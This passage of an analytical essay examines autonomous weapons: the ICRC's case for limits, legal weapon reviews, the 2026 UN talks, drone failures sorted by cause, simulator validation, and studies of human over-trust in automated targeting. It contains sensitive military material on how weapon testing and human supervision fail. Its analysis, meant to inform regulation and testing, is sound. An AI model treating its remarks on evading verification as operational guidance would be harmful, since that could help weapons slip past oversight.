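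The argument begins with the law, which requires commanders to direct attacks only at military targets, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. These duties belong to people, who cannot hand them to a machine. But someone who switches on an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. So before switching it on, the commander has to judge whether every strike it might make would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which it is active.

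A commander can foresee what an autonomous weapon will do only if it can do few things in few places. If a vehicle may spend four hours hunting for targets within three kilometres of a crossroads, the commander has to answer for about 28 square kilometres throughout that time, and a family may walk into any part of that area after the vehicle sets off. Limiting the vehicle to half an hour and a radius of 500 metres reduces the area multiplied by the time by a factor of nearly 300, leaving the commander much less to foresee.

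If nobody can predict what the weapon will do even within such limits, ICRC considers using it equivalent to firing blind. The law forbids weapons that a user cannot direct at a specific military target, so in ICRC's view some unpredictable weapons are already illegal. ICRC worries most about machine-learning weapons that can change how they function after an attack begins, and about swarms that behave in ways no single drone would.

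The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. The treaty would allow others only where there are no civilians, and would limit their targets, area, duration and number of strikes. A person would have to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off. Where that is impossible, the weapons would have to destroy or disable themselves.

The ban on targeting people addresses a danger that remains even when a weapon is predictable. Landmines, for example, are predictable but indiscriminate. A person's status can also change in seconds, as when a wounded soldier drops a rifle. A warship's status doesn't change this way, which is why the ICRC considers ships, radars and missiles more suitable targets. Houses and ordinary trucks are harder to classify, because they become military targets only when someone uses them for military purposes.

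These limits are close to how militaries use most autonomous weapons now. The ICRC reports that most of these weapons attack only objects such as missiles, in places without civilians, and that a person supervises almost all of them. Under the limits, an anti-missile gun at sea could probably stay in service. The armed vehicle could not go to the crossroads while families were sheltering in the village, however well it had done in trials.

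### How predictable is predictable enough?

A supporter of early fielding could reply that armies already use weapons whose effects they can predict only on average. A gunner can't predict where a particular shell will land, only that half the shells will fall within a known distance of the target. If testers can show that a classifier mistakes one bus in 1,000 for an armoured vehicle, the commander has the same kind of knowledge about the weapon that uses it.

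Comparing a classifier's errors to the scatter of artillery shells works only while the classifier's error rate stays the same. The scatter of shells depends on physics that gunners have measured for generations, and the enemy can do little to change it. A classifier that misidentifies one bus in 1,000 on average may misidentify every bus with a ladder on its roof, so its error rate could be much higher if refugees tie ladders to their buses.

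The ICRC's argument is persuasive for weapons that change themselves during an attack, or whose errors testers cannot connect to particular conditions, but less so for an opaque program with a narrow task in a place where conditions hardly vary. The ICRC doubts that a commander could rely on probabilities to anticipate what a complex learning swarm would do. But a learned program that only distinguishes missiles from seabirds over open water might have a more dependable error rate than the older program it replaced. The word "sufficiently" leaves room for such a weapon, and also for governments to disagree about which weapons qualify.

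### Reviewing whether a weapon is lawful

Most states already have a duty to check whether a new weapon is legal before using it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own rules require legal reviews of autonomous weapons.

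A tester reports that the vehicle mistakes one bus in 1,000 for an armoured vehicle. A lawyer then has to decide whether a weapon with that error rate can still be aimed at military targets in its expected use, and the treaty sets no acceptable error rate. The same vehicle could be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful in a town, so the lawyer might approve it with a limit on where it may go.

Lawyers therefore depend on testers. The ICRC argues that reviewers can do their job only if they can understand, predict and explain what the weapon will do. If testers have never tried it in snow, lawyers cannot predict how it will behave there. Hegseth's memo calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of the lawyers receiving the required information. Ten days may be plenty for a familiar radio jammer with complete test results. For a new learned classifier, the important argument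 would be about what information the lawyers could insist on before the ten days began.

The ICRC says that states must repeat a weapon's legal review if a modification alters how the weapon functions, including when a learning program alters itself in a way that affects how it selects or attacks targets. Read strictly, this would require a new review each time the weapon learned something that affected its targeting. No legal office could keep up, which is a strong practical reason to freeze the software before a mission.

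Article 36 reviews are also weak because each state judges its own weapons and need not publish the result. Two governments could apply the same law to the same vehicle and reach different conclusions without anyone outside knowing. The ICRC wants states to keep doing reviews but does not accept them as a substitute for common rules.

### What states agreed in November 2026

Countries are trying to write common rules mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines and incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

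On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, a group of government experts agreed on what a future instrument might contain. In a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's Dutch chair said the contents include a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures to reduce risk. One requirement is that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. This requirement resembles part of the ICRC's formula but is not binding.

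The experts left out much of what a tester would want to know. France listed the missing subjects, including the technical features of tests and evaluations, legal reviews of modified systems, and limits on a system's freedom to alter its own mission. The United States also wanted more time to discuss when and how states should review modifications. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought sweeping last-minute changes and that important paragraphs were missing.

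When the convention's Review Conference then took up the experts' work, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on a treaty. The conference ended early on 21 November without agreeing to negotiations. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding.

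Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that the month before, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. Both descriptions are fair, because states have moved from discussing what an instrument might contain to writing one, but until at least 2028 the convention will add no new legal duty to test autonomous weapons or refrain from using them.

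### Britain and the choice of target

According to RBC-Ukraine, the deleted passages included a requirement for a person to check AI-identified military targets before a strike. It reported that American and Russian delegates removed the requirement during about 15 hours of editing.

Requiring a person to check a target is a weaker safeguard than requiring a person to choose it. Someone choosing a target starts by looking at the scene and may notice an ambulance behind the tank, while someone checking starts with a box that a computer has already drawn around the tank. Even the weaker requirement would prohibit some existing uses, such as the Phalanx's automatic mode, so any workable version would need an exception for such defences. Türkiye objected more broadly, in a statement recorded by the United Nations, that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring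 constant direct human control.

Britain took a middle position in the 2026 talks. In September, its delegation welcomed the experts' report and asked for a new mandate that could win broad support. But The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*, which relays reporting by the *Guardian*, lists Britain among the countries that wanted only a political commitment in November, along with France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye.

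On those terms, a British promise that people will choose or check targets would not be a legal duty under a new treaty. The Ministry of Defence could still put it into its own rules and contracts, and manufacturers would have to design for it. A political promise is also easier to change than a treaty when a new kind of missile makes human checking too slow. But a government can change it just as easily for worse reasons, perhaps during a war that is going badly.

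### The reply that existing law is enough

Russia was the leading opponent of a treaty. Its delegate said in September that existing law applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and wanted each state to decide how people should control them.

A government could find some of this reasonable without sharing Russia's motives. The ban on attacking civilians applies whether a person or a machine fires the weapon. A weapon that identifies a tank more accurately than a frightened 19-year-old soldier could save civilians, and a badly written treaty might ban it. India warned against stigmatising new technology and pointed out that states face different security conditions.

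States disagree about what existing law requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks it already forbids weapons nobody can predict. Governments that share this view would take on few new obligations by writing the ban down. But if governments disagree, relying on existing law means each will apply its own interpretation in its Article 36 reviews, and more testing will not settle which interpretation is right.

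### Rivals who may not hold back

The most practical objection to a ban is that the other side will ignore it. The ICRC partly concedes this, acknowledging that military powers' reluctance to disarm before their potential enemies do has hampered efforts to eliminate anti-personnel mines and stalled nuclear disarmament.

Its best counterexamples are weapons that states banned before anyone had fielded them, such as certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995, so no army had to give up something it relied on. It is partly too late to do this for autonomous weapons, since the Phalanx is 46 years old. It may not be too late for weapons that target people, if the activists are right that independent strikes remain rare.

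Cheating would also be easier to hide than with mines. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but a drone that waits for a person's approval may differ from one that doesn't by only a line of code, which the owner could change the night before an attack. Rules about where and for how long a weapon operates might be somewhat easier to check, because a drone that attacks a town three hours after launch leaves evidence.

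But an army does not always have reason to copy a reckless rival. An unpredictable weapon endangers the army that uses it, because it may attack that army's own troops or get stuck in a bog at the start of an offensive. An army facing faster missiles does need a faster gun, and the ICRC's proposals would allow one. It is much less clear what an army would gain by matching an enemy's badly tested tank-hunting vehicle with one of its own, when it could spend the money on ways to fool the enemy's vehicle.

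## Do test results hold in combat?

Anyone who calls an enemy's vehicle badly tested assumes that better tests would have predicted how it behaves in battle. The main views on certification differ on how well any test can predict that behavior.

Suppose the route-choosing vehicle succeeds in 95 of 100 drives on the range but only 70 of its first 100 combat missions. Supporters of ordinary reliability testing would expect most of the 25 extra failures to come from conditions the testers left out, such as heat, mud or jamming, so adding those conditions to the tests should close most of the gap. Researchers who want to test decisions directly would expect many of the extra failures to be bad choices by a working vehicle in situations nobody had thought to list, so adding heat and mud would close only part of the gap. Engineers who favour a run-time monitor would expect the vehicle to stay within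 its limits even on the missions it failed.

These predictions differ mainly on why weapons fail, so the causes of failure matter more than the number of failures. A flat battery is a hardware failure. A radio link lost behind a hill or jammed satellite navigation is a communications failure. A program that crashes or miscalculates the vehicle's weight has a software fault. In a bad decision, the parts and the program work as designed, but the vehicle still takes the lane through the village when its sensors and maps could have shown that it shouldn't.

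### The Navy's drone boats

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the American company Anduril. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, says the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Personnel were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless somebody corrected and vetted the software configuration immediately. They also accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military.

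This was probably a software fault. Stopping may have been the right response for a boat that could not use its commands, but the idle boats became a hazard to other vessels.

On 23 June, a drone boat capsized the support boat that was towing it out of a Californian harbour and threw the captain into the water. He was rescued and declined medical attention. The Navy told DefenseScoop that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the drone's engine (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). It did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent the command. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) calls the same boat a "rogue drone" that escaped human control for three minutes, but on the Navy's account the boat was carrying out a mistaken command.

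The third accident is harder to classify. During a test off California in July, one drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos, quoted an unnamed person with direct knowledge who blamed both this collision and the capsizing on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

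A software fault caused the stall, but the cause of the collision depends on what the moving boat had detected. If it was steering itself and kept going after detecting the stopped boat, it made a bad decision. If its steering software never received the warning, communications failed. The Navy and the two boats' builders, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment. The Pentagon's innovation unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied software to control some of the vessels. L3Harris said it stood behind its product's "safety, integrity and capability".

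Both builders' boats went into operations despite these accidents. Militarnyi's *US Deploys GARC Naval Drones in Middle East* reports that the Navy later sent BlackSea's model to the region, and according to Sky News Arabia, a Saronic boat helped rescue a stranded helicopter crew during the war with Iran. The rescue is evidence that the boat could be useful in a war zone, but not that it could choose a target.

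### Anduril's aerial drones

During a demonstration in November 2025, an Air Force aircraft released an Altius, an Anduril drone that can carry munitions, over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled to earth in a separate test soon afterwards. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports both crashes, citing an Air Force test summary, but gives no cause for either. On the day of the demonstration, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million.

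The same investigation gives the clearest public example of a drone that performed worse in war than expected. Early in Russia's full-scale invasion, Anduril sent Ukraine about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones, which struggled against Russian electronic warfare. A person with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite-navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming, and that an updated model delivered in December 2023 proved it had learned its lessons.

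If Anduril is right, this case supports the reliability testers, because engineers could identify the missing condition and design for it. But the only public evidence that the update worked is Anduril's word, since Ukraine's armed forces restrict information about how weapons perform. The updated model had a different problem in January 2025, when one spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an American exercise in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor and said it had fixed the problem.

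Anduril called the failures "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. In a longer reply, summarised in Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, it admitted that "we do fail … a lot" and said its engineers ran thousands of tests a year. It described an Altius trial in which checks at another site found a software problem that made the launch tube recoil dangerously. Engineers paused the demonstration, fixed the fault, and flew the drone two days later.

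Tests are meant to find faults, so a company that reports no failures may be testing too gently. But Anduril has not published how many of its tests fail. It says its Altius drone had flown more than 2,000 hours before the two Eglin crashes. If those were the only crashes, the drone crashes about once every 1,000 hours, but if there were 18 others, it crashes about once every 100. Reuters could not determine how many crashes there were.

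### Ten days in the Mojave Desert

In July 2026 the US Army took new drones, command software and sensor-equipped helmets to Fort Irwin, California, for an exercise called Project Convergence Capstone 6. About 9,700 soldiers took part, according to Sky News Arabia's summary of another *Wall Street Journal* report. They fought a simulated battle around the clock for ten days against an American unit playing the Chinese army.

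The temperature reached about 43°C. An Anduril drone overheated and had to land early, and mountains cut other drones off from their operators. Soldiers waited for a drone from Theiss UAV Solutions to charge, then needed another ten minutes to launch it. Ukrainian soldiers can launch a drone of the same size in under a minute. Minval, also summarising the *Journal*, adds that servers overheated and that soldiers wrapped antennas in T-shirts soaked in iced water.

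These are hardware and communications failures. An overheating battery is an ordinary reliability problem and doesn't show whether a drone chooses well. Testers could have put the drones in a hot room, and the heat was foreseeable because, as the *Journal* pointed out, American forces have fought many wars at similar temperatures.

The exercise also gave the drones few chances to make bad decisions. Minval reports that they were not fully autonomous and that soldiers flew them for no more than half their maximum endurance, to save the batteries and avoid losing the aircraft. Geekweek's Polish article *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy* reports that soldiers still had to control flights and restore lost connections. In some units, though, one operator used software to control several drones at once, according to Fakti.bg's *WSJ*.

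Hardware failures can hide bad decisions by software. Suppose soldiers launch 100 drones, heat or lost links end 60 of the flights early, and soldiers fly another 30 by hand. That leaves ten flights in which software chooses the course. If it chooses badly on 5% of flights, there is a 60% chance of seeing no bad choice in those ten. Over 100 flights, the chance would be only 0.6%. The software problem may therefore first show up after the hardware is fixed.

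The Army did not regard the exercise as a failure. Alex Miller, chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff, said it let the Army check companies' claims about their products. One reconnaissance commander, whose unit used 11 drones, told reporters he could now see further and without interruption. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commanded the division testing the new command system, said the system had not always worked perfectly but was much better than in earlier tests.

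### The Air Force's uncrewed fighters

The Air Force is buying uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside its piloted fighters. In June 2026 it gave production contracts to General Atomics, for a design based on its YFQ-42A prototype, and to Anduril, for one based on its YFQ-44A prototype. It wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade.

On 6 April, two months before the contracts, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. This was a software fault that did not involve the aircraft choosing a course of action. Test flights resumed on 21 May after a joint review with the Air Force and a software change.

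The crash shows that a long record helps little once the software changes. The company's president, David Alexander, told Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that its standard autopilot had flown nearly 700,000 sorties. But that autopilot was for long-endurance aircraft that do no heavy manoeuvring. The new one, built for fighter-like turns, had flown about 43 times. If those flights were independent and the crash was the only failure, they demonstrate a reliability of only about 0.89 at 95% confidence.

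Later tests looked more like military operations. In July, an Air Force unit flew YFQ-44As from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews refuelled them, loaded inert missiles and relaunched them. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) says the aircraft also took part in simulated scenarios, but gives no failure figures. Staff from the Air Force's operational test centre watched the exercise under a new, faster process. Their commander, Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, said in MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* that such exercises could supply data for fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process".

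Both types have also fired a real missile over the Mojave Desert, the YFQ-44A in July and the YFQ-42A in November. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026), both shots were at digital targets in secluded airspace. Such a test can show that the missile leaves the aircraft safely, but it provides little evidence about how software would tell an enemy aircraft from an airliner, because no airliner was present.

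Emerald Flag, a December 2026 exercise in Florida, is meant to be more demanding. UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to Florida's Emerald Flag exercise* reports that two aircraft of each type flew in to practise with piloted fighters. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, an officer in the unit that experiments with the drones, said in September that they had not yet done a large exercise "for real". As of early December, the Air Force had published no results.

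### Sorting the failures by cause

| Event | Published explanation | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost drones in Ukraine | Jamming and terrain | Communications |
| Ghost X crash in Germany, January 2025 | Rotor | Hardware |
| Idle drone boats, May 2025 | Software configuration | Software |
| Capsized support boat, June 2025 | "Inadvertent command" of unknown origin | Human error, communications or software |
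| Drone-boat collision, July 2025 | Software failures and human error | Software or communications, possibly a bad decision |
| Two Altius crashes, November 2025 | None | Unknown |
| YFQ-42A crash, April 2026 | Autopilot miscalculation | Software |
| Drones at Fort Irwin, July 2026 | Heat, batteries, hills and interference | Hardware and communications |

None of the eight cases documents a bad decision by a machine, and only the boat collision might plausibly have involved one. At first glance, this supports the reliability testers, who expected familiar kinds of failure.

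But the count is weak evidence that bad decisions are rare. Without the collision and the unexplained Altius crashes, there are six cases. Even if they were a random sample of all failures, finding no bad decisions among them would be consistent with bad decisions causing as many as 39% of failures. The sample isn't random, because reporters hear about crashes but not about drones that take a bad route and land safely. In most of the eight cases, the machine also had little to decide.

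Secrecy and loose labels distort the count further. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, classifies the drone crashes as AI malfunctions without separating them by cause. By that standard, a broken rotor on a self-flying drone is an AI failure. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* covers the capsized support boat, although nobody has said publicly whether software sent the command. Adding up such entries will overstate how often military AI has gone wrong, but counting only proven bad decisions will probably understate it.

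### Checking a simulation against real runs

Live trials are too slow to show that bad decisions are rare, so much of the evidence about a weapon's choices has to come from simulation. Testers first need to validate the simulator by checking how well it predicts what the real weapon does.

To check a simulator, testers pick live runs that cover the conditions they care about and agree in advance how large an error they can accept. They record the simulator's predictions before carrying out the runs. No run goes exactly to plan, so they also repeat the simulation with the wind, ground and traffic that the real machine met. Otherwise they might mistake the effect of a gust of wind for an error in the simulator. If engineers adjust the simulator to match some of the runs, testers have to check it against others, because it will agree with the data used to tune it.

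Suppose a simulator predicts that a drone can fly for 60 minutes at 20°C, and for 0.4 minutes less with each extra degree. Live flights at 10, 20 and 30°C all match the predictions to within a minute. At 43°C, the simulator predicts about 51 minutes, but the real drone lands after 12 because its battery shuts down above 40°C to prevent damage. The programmers had left out the shutdown, and no flight in cooler weather could have revealed this. More flights at 20°C would have made the simulator look more trustworthy without improving its prediction for 43°C.

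A high rate of agreement between simulated and real choices can mislead even within the tested conditions. Suppose the simulated vehicle and the real one take the same road in 97 of 100 matched missions. They agree in all 90 missions where one road is clearly better, but in only seven of the ten close calls. If an enemy used decoys to make 60% of missions close calls, the overall agreement rate would fall to 82%. Testers therefore need to run many of their live tests under conditions close to those where the simulated vehicle switches from one road to the other.

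The need to validate a simulator also limits how much time simulation can save. Testers might run 30,000 simulated missions in under an hour and find three bad decisions, a rate of one in 10,000. But if they have compared the simulator with the real vehicle on only 299 drives and found no differences, they can be 95% confident only that the two differ on no more than about 1% of missions. In the worst case, the real vehicle makes a bad decision on all of those missions where the simulated one did not, and the true rate is about 100 times the simulated one.

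That worst case is pessimistic, because engineers can check the simulated brakes, cameras and radio separately, which takes fewer full missions, and many differences between simulation and reality will be harmless. Testers can also repeat a simulated failure with the real vehicle to see whether it happens, but they can't repeat 29,997 simulated successes that way. Simulation is therefore much better at finding bad decisions than at showing that few remain.

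No military appears to have published figures comparing how often an autonomous weapon chooses badly in simulated and live missions, so we can't tell whether vehicles that choose badly in 2% of simulated missions usually do so in 3% of live ones or in 20%. The nearest public evidence is a Fakti.bg report that drones at Fort Irwin did not always achieve their advertised range because of terrain, wind, interference and airspace restrictions. That report compares advertised range with range in the field, and doesn't cover how well the drones made choices.

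### Evidence that would settle the question

An army could make its testers commit to a prediction before a live trial. In the earlier example, the vehicle chose a sensible route 98 times in 100 in open country and 70 times in 100 in a shelled town. If those rates hold, 100 new missions in each place should produce at most five bad routes in open country and between 21 and 39 in the town, allowing for chance. Three bad routes in open country and 31 in the town would be good evidence that the test results carry over. If the town produced 55 instead, the test results would hold only for open country, and the army would know where to restrict the vehicle.

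The testers would also have to write down beforehand what counts as a bad route. Officers could then judge each choice from the vehicle's logs without knowing how the mission ended, so that driving through a minefield would count as a bad choice even if the vehicle got through. The two sides could also record in advance their competing forecasts of what would cause the extra failures. If bad choices caused one in 20 of them, the reliability testers would have the better case, but if the share were half, adding heat and mud to the trials would clearly not be enough.

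The trial needs an opposing force that is free to invent its own tricks. If the enemy follows a script, the trial tests the weapon only under conditions the scriptwriter thought of. Even an unscripted exercise lacks the fear and destruction of war, so the army should register another forecast before it sends the weapon to war.

Outsiders would then need to know how many missions there were, how many ended early, in how many the software actually chose the course of action, and how many failed from each cause. Armies have a fair reason to keep some of this secret, since describing a decoy that fools a drone would help an enemy build that decoy. Publishing only the rates would reveal much less. For the most sensitive weapons, testers could leave a sealed forecast with an outside body such as GAO, which could later report whether it came true.

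Emerald Flag was an opportunity to try this. DefenseScoop reports that the Air Force declined to discuss its test plans or desired outcomes beforehand and said it would share only "limited details" afterwards.

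## Can a human supervisor catch a bad decision?

When test results do not carry over to combat, the human supervisor may be the last protection against a bad decision. Several views on certification assume that the supervisor will catch at least some of the machine's errors.

Most of the real evidence comes from air defence, where people have supervised automatic weapons for decades. The study *Meaning-less Human Control* examines shootdowns by American forces in 1988 and 2003, and the shootdowns of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020.

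### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only when an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an older system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

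Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In 1992 he urged the Army to be cautious with automatic mode, without success. The Army had just used Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles and, in his account, had become overconfident. It then reduced operators' training and staffed the crews with less experienced people.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew's display showed a missile coming towards them, and the electronic check that should have identified the jet as friendly got no reply. Britain's Ministry of Defence said in its 2004 accident summary that the crew had about one minute to decide and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The rules allowed the crew to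 fire in self-defence, and they did, killing both airmen.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. About ten days later, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found a US Navy F-18, which the interceptor hit, killing the pilot.

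The crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a wrong classification, so over-trust explains much of that case. It explains less of the F-18 case, because commanders had already stopped trusting automatic mode and had added a human check. The check failed because an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. Hawley doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged the F-18. Operators can't use a veto well if they don't know which of their actions will start an attack.

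By Hawley's count, the two shootdowns were among 11 engagements, so almost one in five was against a friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, so an operator who asked how often Patriot mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile would have heard a reassuring answer. But when the screen showed a missile, it was more useful to ask how often such a track turned out to be a friendly aircraft.

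### What investigators concluded about Patriot

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board called for more operator involvement and control.

Hawley agrees that the Army trusted the system naively, but he is less hopeful about fixing the problem. He thinks people are very poor at supervising a machine that rarely needs intervention, because they can't stay alert for long periods or keep track of enough of the situation to step in sensibly. He recalls a general asking how to make crews vigilant at the right time when the job is "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers a highly automated weapon with a badly trained crew to be fully automatic in practice.

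An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not ending the F-18 engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. The operator absorbs the blame when the whole system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

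After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units fired no more missiles in that war, and there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. Hawley points out that if there had been, crews often wouldn't have had time to get permission to fire.

### The crew of the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the case as an example of too little trust. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

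The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing along a commercial air route and sending a civilian code. But crew members reported that it was descending, and linked it to a signal they took to be from an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat.

The crew expected an attack and misread the data from Aegis. They probably did not weigh the data and decide to distrust it. An instruction to trust Aegis would have helped only if somebody had first read the data correctly.

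Training crews to doubt their machines more might prevent another Tornado shootdown but not a mistake like the one aboard the Vincennes. It could even make that kind of mistake more likely, by teaching crews to prefer their own reading of events. Testers who plant only bad recommendations will miss this danger. They also need to put crews under stress when the machine is right and see whether they overrule it.

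### Random advice about whether to kill

Accidents like these are too rare to show how often operators make mistakes, so researchers have turned to experiments. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 people act as drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures marked with enemy or civilian symbols, each for about two-thirds of a second. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which one it had.

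A humanlike robot then gave its opinion. Participants did not know that it chose at random and agreed with them half the time. They answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

When the robot agreed, participants almost never changed their answer. When it disagreed, they changed it 58.3% of the time, and they reversed the decision about whether to kill 61.9% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of rounds. After the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than tossing a coin. Those averages are enough to work out roughly what happened in every 100 disagreements, if first answers were as accurate in those rounds as in the others:

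| First answer | Number | Participant switched | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 72 | 38 | 34 |
| Wrong | 28 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 54 |

Participants gave up 38 right answers and corrected 20 wrong ones. They had some sense of when they were wrong, since they abandoned about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their right ones. But they changed their minds so readily that the advice lowered their overall accuracy.

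The participants may not have been unreasonable. Their confidence in their first answers averaged only 55 on a 0–100 scale. People who thought they were nearly guessing, and that the robot could probably see better than they could, had good reason to switch. The robot said it could be wrong, but participants never found out whether any answer was right, so they couldn't discover that it was useless. Holbrook and colleagues therefore showed that people trust an untested machine too much, but not that they ignore clear evidence of its mistakes.

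The participants also could not look at the marked picture again, while the armed vehicle's operator can study a map or ask a nearby unit about the village. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend the task to model how the military identifies targets.

People may be more sceptical of a machine's moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, several participants said they did not trust a computer's morals, and none of those with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. This is weaker evidence than a record of what they did, because few people would say they follow anything blindly. People may well doubt a machine's ethics but still trust what it detects, so an operator might question the vehicle's judgement about whether to pass occupied houses, yet believe its report that the houses are empty.

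### Following a robot that has already gone wrong

In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether seeing a robot fail would make people more careful about following it. The robot guided 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room, taking a poor route for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot pointed towards an exit the participants had not used, and all 26 followed it, including those it had just led along a poor route. In smaller follow-up trials, some people followed its directions even towards a dark room with no visible exit.

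Participants may have assumed that a university would not let a robot lead them into real danger. They also had seconds to choose, in smoke, and the robot seemed to be there for emergencies. A soldier may make similar assumptions about equipment the army has issued.

Not everyone defers to a machine so completely. The Straits Times article describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. That figure is alarming for a car maker, but about 70% of people intervened. An object in the road is much easier to recognise as a problem than a wrong exit in an unfamiliar building.

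### Nine countries and West Point

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on military decisions, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, Russia and China. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore leave soldiers more prone to over-trust than no course.

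In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI probably helped, but say they can't prove it.

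There are other possible explanations. West Point chooses its students, so the cadets may have been more careful before they arrived. They were all at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Only 45% of the invited cadets completed the survey, in return for a small amount of course credit. They spent a median of 12 minutes on it, long enough to measure a first reaction to advice but not how people react after months of good advice.

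A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

### How far civilians stand for trained crews

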